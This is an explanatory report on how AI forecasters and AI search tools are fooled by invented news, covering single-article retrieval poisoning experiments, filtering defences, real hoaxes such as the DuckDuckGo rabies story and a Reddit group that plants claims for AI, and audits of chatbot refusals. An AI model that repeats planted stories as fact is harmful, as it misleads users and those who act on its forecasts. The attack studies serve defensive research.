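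This effect is larger for events that would have been more widely reported. Let *m* be the probability that the model would remember a real withdrawal from before its cutoff. If it remembers nothing, it should multiply the odds that the withdrawal happened by 1 − *m*. Suppose the report alone would justify even odds. For a famous trial with *m* = 0.9, the odds fall to 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. For an obscure trial with *m* = 0.05, the probability only falls to about 49%. If the reported withdrawal is from after the cutoff, *m* is close to zero for both trials and the probability stays at about 50%.

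Obscure claims would therefore be the clearest test. If a model accepted far more of them when they were dated after its cutoff, its lack of memory could not justify the difference, and the recent date would be the likely cause. If the difference appeared only for famous trials, the model might be making reasonable use of what it would expect to remember. This could also account for part of the unexplained rise in FutureBench, where the older questions came from notable events that a model might expect to have read about.

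Measuring how well a model tells true claims from false ones would also require true claims. These are harder to arrange, because changing the date of a real 2026 withdrawal to 2024 makes the claim false. The experimenter would have to use different real withdrawals from before and after the cutoff, matched as closely as possible on subject and amount of coverage.

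## One invented news article and the forecasts built on it

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked models about the false claim itself. A forecasting system instead uses a claim as evidence for something else. For example, a report that a regulator has fined a company suggests that its shares will fall, and someone may trade on that forecast. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) measured how far a single invented article moves such forecasts, using five models much newer than most of those in FutureBench.

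A model that read the article usually changed its forecast to agree with it. All the invented events came after the models' cutoffs, so the study can't show whether the recent date made the articles more convincing. When tested on spotting the invented articles, the models did much better than their forecasts would suggest.

### How a forecasting system gets its news

Suppose someone asks a forecasting system whether Disney's shares will rise over the next five days. The system retrieves passages from a news archive, and a language model reads them and returns a forecast. The simplest systems run one search and query one model once.

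Larger systems search many times and combine several forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several copies of a model search and forecast independently. A supervising language model then looks for disagreements among the copies and searches for evidence that might resolve them. According to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, xAI's system lets Grok 4.20 search the web and X, and averages eight forecasts without a supervisor.

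Such systems may now forecast well enough for people to rely on them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems are statistically indistinguishable from people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the human forecasts in the comparison date from 2024.

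The attacker in Zhang and Stadie's study knows the forecasting question and wants to push the answer in one direction. All he can do is publish one invented article before the forecast date. He has no access to the model or the search software and can't see the queries. The article gives the model no instructions and makes no forecast, so the model has to infer what the news implies.

One invented article reported that the Federal Trade Commission had fined Disney $2.5 billion over its streaming bundles. Before the article was in the archive, a copy of xAI's system predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% in five days. Once the article was there, the system found it and predicted a 2.4% fall.

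### The questions and the knowledge check

Zhang and Stadie tested their attack on 183 questions about share prices and 308 yes-or-no questions about sports, politics and economic releases. The yes-or-no questions came mostly from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The forecast dates fell between February and August 2026. For each period, Zhang and Stadie built an archive from two weeks of real news and removed passages that gave away later outcomes.

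Language models that were not being tested wrote the invented articles. Zhang and Stadie searched the web for real reports of the same events, and one of them reviewed the invented articles before use. They kept these articles in private archives and never put them on the web.

The five models tested were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. Before each period, the experimenters asked every model about roughly 20 dated events from 2026 without giving it any text. The models answered "unknown" every time, although they could answer four control questions about earlier events. In a further check of 18 market questions, Grok 4.20 correctly stated one outcome, which was already the favourite. Excluding that question and four with faulty articles did not change the main result for the markets.

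Training had therefore given the models no information about the period that could contradict an invented fine or lawsuit. They still had general knowledge of the companies and, in the main test, four genuine passages alongside the invented one. The stock-forecasting prompt also included a warning that the evidence might be unreliable and an instruction to weigh it critically.

### Forecasts after reading the article

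Zhang and Stadie placed the article first among the five passages to measure its effect separately from the chance of finding it. They then calculated the reversal rate, which is the share of forecasts originally contrary to the article that changed to match it. The rate was 82% for stocks and 74% for the market questions.

Every model was susceptible to the invented article. On stocks, the rate ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. Claude Sonnet 5 did not answer the market questions, where the rate for the other four models was between 73% and 77%.

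Some forecasts would have changed anyway, because models vary from run to run and many of the predicted share movements were close to zero. When the experimenters repeated the stock forecasts without an invented article, 17% of the opposing forecasts reversed. For the market questions, the rate was about 5% in runs where the search had not found the article. Ordinary variation therefore accounts for only a small part of the effect.

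Subject mattered more than the choice of model on the market questions. The invented article reversed 88% of opposing forecasts in politics and 83% in economics, but only 51% in sports. This may be because an invented injury still leaves the result of a match uncertain, while an invented policy decision can almost settle a question about that policy. Even in sports, the invented article moved 37% of all forecasts across the 50% line, compared with 7% for a genuine article.

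A user who checked only the system's average accuracy would be unlikely to notice that its forecasts now followed the attacker's guesses. On stocks, the forecasts got the direction right 48% of the time without the article and 52% with it, a difference that could be chance. But accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the article pointed the wrong way, and rose from 46% to 86% when it pointed the right way. The attacker guessed right about half the time, so the losses and gains cancelled out.

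### Genuine articles as a control

A model might change its forecast whenever it gets a new document, whether or not the document is true. To test this, Zhang and Stadie used a separate set of questions and put a genuine article from the same period in the first position. They couldn't calculate a reversal rate because nobody had chosen a direction for the genuine article, so they counted changed decisions instead. A decision could be up, down, or, if the predicted movement was too small to act on, no call.

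The genuine article changed the decision in 22% of stock forecasts, and the invented one changed it in 64%. On the market questions, where the decision is yes or no, the genuine article changed 17% of decisions and the invented one changed 52%. The typical change in the predicted stock return was 0.2 percentage points with the genuine article and 1.0 with the invented one. Zhang and Stadie conclude that about a third of the effect comes from seeing a new document and the rest from the invented claim.

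The control is useful but imperfect, because the invented article was both false and far more relevant than the genuine one, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. An attacker can invent exactly the event that would move Disney's shares this week, while a real article from the same fortnight may mention Disney only in passing. The experimenters also deliberately used a genuine article that the search had not returned.

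The selection of the stock articles widened the gap further. Zhang and Stadie used an invented stock article only if it moved the forecast of another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in the attacker's direction. They didn't apply this test to the genuine articles or the market articles. The market articles still changed three times as many decisions as genuine news, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

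A better control would be a true report of an equally important event, such as a real $2.5 billion fine, which ought to change a model's forecast. Without that comparison, the 82% reversal rate shows how much an invented article can influence forecasts, but not that it influences them more than a true one would.

The study also never varied the date of an event. In another of its tests, GLM-5.3 Flash explained a forecast by calling an invented lawsuit the "dominant same-day evidence", so the date may have influenced the forecast. But same-day news should count for more than older news in a five-day share forecast. The models also reacted less when forecasting further ahead. On a separate set of stock questions, the article reversed 72% of opposing seven-day forecasts and 54% of opposing 30-day ones.

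### Smaller forecasting models

Lu and Zhang (2026), in *The Corroboration Illusion*, ran a similar experiment at about the same time on three forecasting systems built on small open models (7 to 8 billion parameters). They used an archive of 17.4 million news articles and 500 questions with known outcomes, all from after the models' cutoffs. In one system, adding a single invented article to the archive flipped 56% of the forecasts that had been on the other side of 50%. Running the system twice without the article flipped 12%.

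The control addresses relevance more directly. For each question, the model that wrote the slanted articles also wrote balanced ones on the same topic. Five balanced articles raised the average forecast by about 4 percentage points, while five slanted toward "yes" raised it by about 21. The model wrote both sets for the question, so relevance can't account for most of the difference.

The balanced articles weren't entirely neutral. One about the cryptocurrency company Tether reported subpoenas and a reserve shortfall of nearly $1 billion, which would worry anyone asked whether the company would become insolvent. The balanced articles contain invented facts too, so they can't show how the models would have responded to true reports.

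Genuine news misled these small models as well. Only 15% of the events in the questions happened, but one system gave them an average probability of 33% without any news and 49% with genuine news. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treats any relevant report as strong evidence. Labelling the invented articles as coming from major news agencies or from obscure websites made no difference.

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, found similar behaviour in an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained for forecasting. They added one misleading article to each of 489 questions. For 81% of the questions, the model adopted the article's evidence and cited it. For another 15%, it mentioned the article but did not adopt its evidence. A reader of the model's reasoning could therefore usually see which article had moved the forecast, but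 would still have to check whether the article was true.

### Asking the models which article was invented

Zhang and Stadie next tested whether the models could recognise the invented stories when asked directly. They used 195 sets of passages, each with one invented article and four genuine passages. They showed a model one passage at a time, gave it the forecast date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The table shows how often each model said yes for invented and for genuine passages. Discrimination is the difference between these two rates, in percentage points. The last column is calculated from the same rates, assuming that 1% of all passages are invented.

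| Model | Invented articles flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Discrimination | Flagged passages that would be invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 91.8% | 19.9% | 71.9 | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 41.7% | 58.3 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53.3% | 46.7 | 1.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68.1% | 31.9 | 1.5% |
| All four | 97.9% | 45.7% | 52.2 | 2.1% |

The models identified nearly every invented article, but they also labeled almost half of the genuine news as fabricated. Claude Sonnet 5 missed no invented articles but labeled about two thirds of the genuine passages as fabricated. GLM-5.3 Flash missed a few invented articles but mislabeled far fewer genuine passages.

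Suppose 100 of 10,000 passages are invented. The models would flag about 98 of the invented passages and 4,554 (46%) of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only about 2% of the 4,652 flagged passages would be invented. For half of the flagged passages to be invented, the models would have to flag only about 1% of the genuine ones.

A flag is weak evidence that a passage is invented, because the models flag invented passages only about twice as often as genuine ones. A flag therefore raises the chance that a passage is invented from 1% to only about 2%. The absence of a flag is more informative. Only two of the 100 invented passages would go unflagged, along with 5,346 genuine ones, so the chance that an unflagged passage is invented falls from 1% to about 0.04%.

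The 1% is an illustration, because the real share is unknown and depends on what the search returns. In the test, one passage in five was invented, so invented passages made up about 35% of those flagged. A system under attack might face similar proportions on the targeted question, but it would have no way to identify that question.

Zhang and Stadie then showed the models all five passages, told them that exactly one was fabricated, and asked which. The models identified the fabricated passage in 94% of the sets, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

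The yes-or-no answers alone can't explain this result. If a model had flagged each passage separately and then picked at random among the flagged ones, it would have found the invented article only about 40% of the time. The separate verdicts must therefore have left out some of the models' information about which passage looked most suspicious. The models could rank the passages well but could not tell when the most suspicious one was suspicious enough to reject, so Zhang and Stadie's claim that the models cannot tell invented news from genuine news is too strong.

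It isn't clear what made the invented articles stand out. Software for detecting machine-written text placed about a third of the invented stock articles outside the normal range for genuine news, so the models may have been reacting partly to the writing. If so, they would do worse against a hoax written by a skilled person. The absence of such a major event from the other four passages may also have affected their responses.

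The models made little use of this ability when forecasting. An AI judge read three models' explanations for their stock forecasts in the simplest set-up. It found that 95% of the forecasts relied on the invented event and only 6% of the explanations questioned whether it was real. When asked about fabrication, the models doubted nearly half of the genuine news, so neither their forecasts nor their answers about fabrication help a user decide whether to believe a particular story.

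### Doubts that did not change the forecast

Zhang and Stadie also built copies of the Bridgewater and xAI systems from their published descriptions. This time they added the invented article to the archive and let each system search as it normally would. The first figure in each table cell is how often the search found the article. The second is the share of opposing forecasts that reversed, including cases where the search didn't find the article.

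| System | Stocks | Sports | Politics | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one forecast | 17% / 33% | 23% / 16% | 33% / 31% | 28% / 30% |
| Copy of AIA Forecaster | 88% / 33% | 88% / 22% | 98% / 63% | 89% / 46% |
| Copy of xAI's system | 90% / 41% | 85% / 26% | 97% / 74% | 83% / 57% |

For stocks, the larger systems found the article in about 90% of runs because they searched so many times. The simple system and the copy of AIA Forecaster both reversed 33% of opposing stock forecasts, but for different reasons. The simple system rarely found the article, and about 20% of its opposing forecasts reversed even when it didn't find it. The copy of AIA Forecaster nearly always found the article but read it among about 22 passages, which weakened its effect.

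Combining forecasts gave little protection when the model was easily persuaded. With the article placed in the search results, the copy of AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of opposing stock forecasts when it ran on Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash, and 96% when it ran on Grok 4.20.

The copies used archives of only 3,000 to 4,500 passages and lacked the companies' own search tools, so the real systems might find such an article less often. But even with millions of genuine articles in its archive, Lu and Zhang's small forecasting system retrieved 84% of the invented ones, although it kept more results per search.

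Alur and colleagues describe checking the facts in individual forecasts as one use of the searches run by AIA Forecaster's supervisor, so the supervisor seems well placed to stop an invented story. In 29% of the attacked runs, the copy's supervisor flagged that the event rested on a single report or was missing from other coverage. Its forecast could replace the average of the others only when its confidence was high. With the article placed in the search results, the supervisor's forecast replaced the average in 10 of 300 runs.

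Giving the supervisor more power might not have helped. When the system searched on its own, the supervisor overrode the average in 15 of 180 runs, and 11 of those changes moved the forecast toward the invented article. In all 11, the supervisor's own searches had returned the same article. A model may treat finding the same story again as confirmation, even though it adds no independent evidence.

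The models did no better when articles openly contradicted each other. In one test, Zhang and Stadie supplied two invented articles with opposite implications for the same share price. Most of the models' explanations (83%) mentioned the conflict, but none of the 614 hedged on whether the price would rise or fall. Only 31% of forecasts were for changes too small to act on, compared with 68% when the models had read neither article. The models could not abstain because the prompt required a numeric answer, but they could have predicted almost no change.

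Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, found a similar gap in older open models that gave advice on subjects such as health and finance. Models that more often acknowledged contradictions between documents did not give safer advice. Telling the models they could express uncertainty cut dangerous advice from Qwen2.5-7B by about half, but increased it for Llama 3 8B. Yu and colleagues caution that their automated judges greatly overestimated the danger, so the direction of these results is more reliable than their size.

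### The cost of filtering

When Zhang and Stadie deleted every passage the models flagged as suspicious, reversals fell from 74% to 23%, about the level they would expect from ordinary variation. They also split the archive into eight parts, so that one article could affect only one forecast, and taking the median of the eight forecasts worked about as well.

Both defences worked against a single article, but each failed against an attacker who adapted to it. Combining them worked better until the attacker put in more effort. Only a company that controls its own archive can split it, so this isn't an option for a system that searches the open web.

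Even when there was no attack, the combined defence discarded 39% of the genuine passages that the system retrieved and changed 29% of decisions. Rerunning the undefended system changed 9%. With the defence, the share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%, and each forecast needed 48 calls to a model.

These drawbacks did not clearly reduce accuracy, but accuracy is a poor measure of them here. Without a defense, the stock forecasts were right only about half the time, so losing some of the news behind them could hardly make them less accurate. Accuracy could fall more in a system that relied more on the news.

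Filtering also disproportionately removes the news that people most need. Used alone, the filter removed 34% of genuine passages overall, but 47% of the genuine articles that the experimenters added as fresh news. Removing only the most suspicious passage in every five would lose less genuine news, about 20% on a day without an attack. Given the 94% result, this might also catch most single invented articles. But on a day without an attack, the removed passage could easily be the one that reported a real and surprising event.

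Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with only one source, which would let a system act on the doubts the supervisor already records. They did not test how much genuine news this rule would discount, and many true stories start with a single report.

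## Invented deaths and contests reported by AI search

Zhang and Stadie kept their invented articles in private archives, where only the systems under test could read them. On the open web, anyone can publish a false story where commercial search tools will find it. In 2026 such tools reported at least two invented events as real, the death of a president and a hot-dog eating contest. Journalists documented the answers well, but the explanations for them are mostly inferred. NewsGuard and Full Fact, two organisations that track misinformation, have tested chatbots on larger sets of false claims already in circulation.

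### The deaths of Trump and Vance

In June 2026, someone searched DuckDuckGo for "when did trump die of rabies". Donald Trump was alive, but Search Assist, which writes short AI answers to DuckDuckGo searches, wrote that he had reportedly died of rabies on June 7, 2026. It also wrote that Vice President JD Vance had died of the disease and that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, had recommended unconventional treatments.

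The answer cited two pages. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) identifies them as a false article from a site called WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. According to Gândul's *Funcția AI a DuckDuckGo spune utilizatorilor că Trump și Vance au murit*, the ABC report was about a real case of rabies in Ohio and mentioned neither Trump nor Vance.

The WKNA49 article claimed that Vance bit Trump on purpose, on Kennedy's advice that the infection would confer "superpowers". The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* wrongly calls WKNA49 an official news channel. Gândul describes it as a site that imitates a local newsroom, publishes automated content and takes several of its stories directly from jokes on Reddit.

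Those jokes came from r/poisonai, a Reddit group whose members post absurd claims as fact, hoping AI models will repeat them. The group started in January 2026 and had about 45,000 members by June. One of its favourite stories was that Vance had died of rabies on June 5. Members wrote dozens of posts about it and scolded AI models that correctly called the story false.

DuckDuckGo admitted on its official account that the hoax had fooled it. The company later corrected the answer, promised changes to Search Assist, and said the feature had been "deliberately tricked". The Brave browser's assistant had also repeated the hoax. Brave replied that search engines and AI systems are not oracles, and that their results can reflect fabricated articles until the context becomes clear.

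### From the Reddit jokes to the answer

Neither of the cited pages was on Reddit. The answer cited WKNA49, and shared details connect WKNA49 to the Reddit group, but nobody has established who wrote the article or why. Whoever wrote it may have meant to fool an AI system, or may only have wanted to fill a website cheaply.

Some accounts state a cause more confidently than the evidence allows. Tom's Guide reports that DuckDuckGo's chatbot took the false story of Trump's death from Reddit. The OECD's AI-generated summary, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data from a Reddit group".

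The false claim is less likely to have come from training data than from a web search. The supposed death was on June 7 and the false answer was public by June 25, which left little time to train a model on the hoax and release it. DuckDuckGo says in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web for relevant content and generates a brief answer from what it finds, so the model could have taken the claim from the WKNA49 page without being trained on it.

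It is also unclear which model that was. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) lists five models from Anthropic, Mistral and OpenAI that DuckDuckGo was using. They include Claude Haiku 4.5, whose training data end in July 2025, and the older GPT-OSS-120B. The invented death almost certainly came after the cutoff of all five, so their training data could not have shown whether Trump was alive on June 8.

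The model could still have rejected the story without any recent news, because a vice president biting the president to give him superpowers is about as plausible as a microchip from the World Economic Forum. Finding the news on only one obscure local site should also have counted heavily against it, since every large news organisation would have reported a sitting president's death within minutes.

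The wording of the query probably kept that evidence out of the results. A search for Trump, death and rabies favours pages that contain those words. Reports of what Trump did later in June showed that he was alive, but few of them would have mentioned rabies. The ABC report probably appeared because it was about a death from rabies. Dellinger suggests that the AI invented connections between its sources, which is possible, but DuckDuckGo has not published the passages the model read. The model may have treated the ABC report as confirmation, or the software may only have attached the link to the answer.

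Either way, the link could make a reader think ABC had corroborated the answer, although its report supported only the claim that rabies can kill people. According to DuckDuckGo's help pages, each answer comes with one or two sources, and this one listed ABC, a trusted name, beside an unknown source.

The query was also worded as if Trump had died. Guo and colleagues found that models often build on a false assumption in a question even when they can identify it as false if asked directly. Search Assist might have answered correctly if the user had asked whether Trump was alive. Few people would search for the date of his death from rabies unless they had already seen the story or wanted to test the tool, so the answer may not have misled many users.

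### A hot-dog contest in South Dakota

In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, planted a false story on his personal website, which gets little traffic. The article was about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It gave the results of a made-up contest, supposedly held recently in South Dakota, with Germain in first place. Some of his rivals were real reporters and others were invented.

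In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. Landymore quotes him in *It's Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People* as naming both Google's Gemini chatbot and its AI search tools.

Germain had chosen a subject with almost no competition. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* notes that Google's record of searches for the topic is a flat line, which made it easy for one page to dominate. There was no genuine report of a hot-dog contest among technology journalists to contradict him, and nobody had a reason to write that no such contest had taken place.

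Two follow-ups are more informative about the role of recency than the original test. Germain also published a page about traffic police who were supposedly famous for hula-hooping. He invented the officers and named each one's police department, but his description of the page doesn't present it as news. When his interviewer, Kendra Pierre-Louis, searched Google for the topic during their conversation, the AI answer described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who directed traffic with hoops. The system repeated an invented claim without any recent event to make it persuasive.

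Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, later tried to take Germain's title by publishing an article that ranked herself first after another contest, which Germain remembers as being in Paris. The AI system still named Germain as the champion, though he could not recall whether it was Google's or ChatGPT.

If AI search always favored the latest report, Notopoulos should have replaced Germain. Germain thinks his story prevailed because it appeared on more pages, including his own article, several blog posts and a BBC report that repeated the claim to say it was false. That is plausible, but it is a guess. The system may never have retrieved Notopoulos's article, in which case her failure to replace him isn't evidence of how a model weighs an older claim against a newer one.

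The same method has commercial uses. Germain found AI tools repeating a company's fake study in answers about a medical product and sponsored content in answers about personal finance. He also recalled a study in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, cited a company's ranking of itself in about 44% of cases. Google and OpenAI told him they knew about the problem and were working on it.

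Google later changed its spam policies to explicitly cover attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Google describes the new wording as a clarification of rules it already enforced, so Germain's article may have had little to do with the change. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such a rule is difficult to enforce at the source. Google has to identify a page as manipulation before it can act on it, which may be difficult for a page like Germain's, a short post on a real journalist's website.

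### When chatbots stopped declining

Until about 2025, many chatbots avoided repeating false news by declining to discuss the news. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. It measured what happened as chatbots began to answer questions about the news.

Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* describes how NewsGuard tests chatbots. NewsGuard keeps a catalogue of provably false claims spreading online, on subjects such as politics, health, international affairs and companies. Its researchers present the claims to the chatbots in three kinds of prompt: a neutral question, a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and a malicious prompt meant to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

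Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of responses that repeated the false claim rose from 18% to 35%, and the share that declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. The last two rows of the table are calculated from these figures, assuming that every response repeated the claim, rejected it or declined to answer.

| Outcome | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
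| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Rejected the false claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim, as a share of answers given | 26% | 35% |

The chatbots repeated twice as many falsehoods, but they also rejected more of them. Refusals fell by 31 percentage points, while repeated falsehoods rose by 17 points and rejections by 14. Among responses that gave an answer, the false share rose from 26% to 35%, a much smaller increase than in the headline figures.

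NewsGuard tested only false claims, so its figures show the benefits of refusing to answer but not the drawbacks. NewsGuard acknowledges, in a passage quoted by The Decoder, that refusals gave an "illusion of safety but left users in the dark".

The causes are hard to separate because developers made the chatbots more willing to answer at the same time as they connected them to live web search, which can retrieve the false story. NewsGuard blames both changes. Perplexity's results suggest that fewer refusals cannot be the whole explanation. In August 2024 Perplexity rejected every false claim without refusing to answer, but a year later it repeated 47% of them. Claude stayed at 10% and Mistral's chatbot at 37%.

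Some of these changes may be due to chance or to different claims. The published rates for individual chatbots, such as 56.67%, 46.67% and 16.67%, are all multiples of one thirtieth. Each chatbot therefore probably answered 30 prompts, as it would if NewsGuard used ten false claims in three wordings. Gemini's rise from 7% to 17% would then mean three more bad answers. A test of current news also has to replace its claims as they age, and the 2025 set may have been harder.

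The overall rate combines wrong answers to sincere questions with failures on malicious prompts, such as requests for a persuasive article based on a false claim. A chatbot that writes such an article has failed a safety test, but it has not necessarily treated the claim as true.

One of NewsGuard's examples resembles an invented news update. A Russian influence operation called Storm-1516 spread a false story that Igor Grosu, the speaker of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. When researchers asked ten chatbots about it in August 2025, six repeated the story as fact. Claude was one of the six, although it had the lowest overall rate of repeating false claims.

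According to The Decoder, the story came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites designed to fill the web with material for AI systems to pick up. A chatbot that judged the story by how many sites repeated it would find plenty of support, but none of it would be independent. Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting the Pravda sites directly in March 2025, but blocking them did not solve the problem, because Copilot still cited the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform.

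NewsGuard sells its ratings and its data on false claims, and AI developers are natural customers, so it has a commercial interest in showing that chatbots need better information about sources. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of its figures, though it doesn't make them wrong. The figures are also out of date, because the developers have since replaced most of the models behind these chatbots.

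### Questions before and after a fact check

In February 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact began asking language models about claims it was about to debunk. A reporter wrote a neutral question that a reader might ask and put it to three versions of Gemini, to Grok and to ChatGPT shortly before the fact check appeared. Full Fact asked again after publication.

Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in the first five months, 33 before publication and six afterwards. A single entry can cover several models. Because Full Fact did not count correct answers, we cannot calculate a rate from the total or compare it with NewsGuard's 35%.

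In 27 of the 33 entries from before publication, a model misjudged a picture or video, which is a different error from accepting a false report of an appointment or death. Several models, for example, accepted as real an AI-generated photograph of a damaged window on a Ryanair plane. These errors may reflect weak image analysis more than trust in a news report. In one of the few text-only entries, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that Katie Hopkins, a right-wing commentator, had reportedly confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons, which never happened.

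In another case, Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, over the city's priorities. One Gemini model correctly answered that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had expressed concerns about Khan's policies, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. The claim about Prince William had come from the same kind of source.

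The AI tools also sometimes rejected true information. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated, and gave the same answer after the fact check. Grok attributed an invented remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. When Full Fact repeated the question, Grok left out the remark but denied that Mamdani was mayor. He had taken office in January 2026, so Grok may have relied on older training data.

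The second round of questions is the most useful part of the project because it repeated the same claims after the available evidence had changed. Every model that had got the Ryanair picture wrong corrected its answer once the fact check was online, as did the models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they corrected their answers about Hopkins and a fake image of burning ambulances.

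These corrections support the view that models often accept false news because they find nothing that contradicts it. When a corrected answer cites the fact check, that is good evidence that the fact check caused the correction. Without that citation, the model might have changed its answer anyway, since answers vary between attempts. Full Fact had no comparison group of claims it asked about twice without publishing anything in between.

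Some models also continued to accept fake images after they had been fact-checked. Two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated image of Earth supposedly taken from the Artemis II spacecraft, and Grok accepted a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. The models may not have retrieved the fact checks, or they may have read them and kept their answers.

Full Fact tested the models through the interfaces that developers use to build software, and OpenAI and Google both objected that ordinary users have a different experience. OpenAI added that some prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google also called the Gemini models out of date. That is fair for the two versions of Gemini 2.5 that Full Fact tested, but Full Fact describes the third model, Gemini 3, as Google's most recent generation.

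Google also reported that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in the company's own test. But Google ran that test after Full Fact had contacted it. By then, the web contained fact checks of the claims, whereas few or no web pages had disputed them when Full Fact first asked. The result doesn't show how the website would have answered a few days earlier, when users would have needed help most.

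### Date, missing coverage or repetition

The rabies hoax and Germain's test show that commercial products will repeat an invented event with very little support, in Germain's case within a day. They do not show how often this happens, because reporters write about the hoaxes that work. The subreddit r/poisonai alone has produced many stories that no search tool is known to have repeated. The controlled experiments with invented articles are a better guide to the rate.

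The public cases are even weaker evidence of why the tools were fooled. In each, the date was recent, contrary coverage was scarce, and the system's input included a text that asserted the claim. Neither hoax was tested alongside a matched claim about an older event, so all three explanations remain possible.

The case of the hula-hooping officers suggests that a false claim can be accepted without a recent date. Full Fact's second round suggests that missing coverage matters, and Brave's explanation about context points to the same cause. The rabies story points to simple repetition, because general knowledge should have been enough for any model to flag it as doubtful. But a handful of cases on different subjects and systems can't settle how much each cause contributes.

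A reporter could run a matched test on the open web by inventing two equally obscure contests, one in 2016 and one in 2026, publishing the results on similar websites on the same day, and asking several search tools the same neutral question about each. The tools would need to show which pages they had retrieved. Otherwise, a difference between the contests could come from the search program ranking the newer event higher, as the rerankers in Fang and colleagues' experiment did with newer dates, rather than from the model being more likely to accept it.

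Such a test would leave false pages where other people's searches can find them. Google's answers still included Germain's invented police officers when Pierre-Louis looked, after Germain had publicly explained how the trick worked. A private archive like Zhang and Stadie's avoids that problem, but it leaves out the search engines, spam filters and source rankings that determine whether a hoax reaches the model.

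## What Claude's published instructions say about recent events

Anthropic uses the system prompts for its Claude apps to instruct its models on how to treat claims about recent events, and it publishes many of these prompts with dates. In July 2024, its prompt for Claude Opus 3 had no rule on whether to accept such claims. By July 2026, Anthropic was telling a new model neither to confirm nor to deny claims about events after its training cutoff if it couldn't verify them without a search. A model that follows this rule and can't search responds to true and invented news in the same way. Anthropic made an exception for one surprising event, which it described in the prompt itself.

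The prompts show what Anthropic asks of its models, which may not always comply. The published record is also incomplete. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off, but not the versions for chats with search on. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from its published prompt, and the model described separate blocks of instructions for web search and other features. A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but this one fits Anthropic's statement.

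Anthropic's published prompts don't apply to software that other developers build on Claude. Lai and Huang wrote their own prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they didn't test Anthropic's wording.

### How the wording changed

According to Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2026), the July 2024 prompt asked the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would if talking to someone from the current date. Such a person, told of a new appointment in 2024, would probably find it believable but be unable to confirm it. The model had to infer this from the prompt. The prompt also told the model to ask for pasted text when someone expected it to open a link, without mentioning that the pasted text might be false. Anthropic's May 2026 version kept all of this wording.

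By autumn 2025 Anthropic had added explicit rules that differed by model. Under its first prompt, which Willison dates to October 15, 2025, Claude Haiku 4.5 "neither agrees with nor denies" claims about events after January 2025. It tells the person that it can't know either way and suggests turning on web search. Anthropic told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for current news without asking permission, and to be especially careful to search when asked about deaths, elections, appointments or major incidents. Anthropic probably wrote the first rule for chats without search and the second for chats with it.

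In November 2025, Anthropic explained in its instructions for Claude Opus 4.5 that the model should stay neutral on claims about recent events because it can't verify them when search is off. Anthropic also changed "can't know either way" to "often can't know either way", which allows for claims the model can judge without recent news.

The Opus 4.5 prompt still referred to events that "occurred" after the cutoff, which assumes the claim is true. Anthropic added events that "might have occurred" in the April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7. It also instructed the model to search again if the first results were off target, and to answer from the results instead of making the person look through them. Those instructions are about finishing a task, but a model that applied them to news might rely too readily on whatever page it found.

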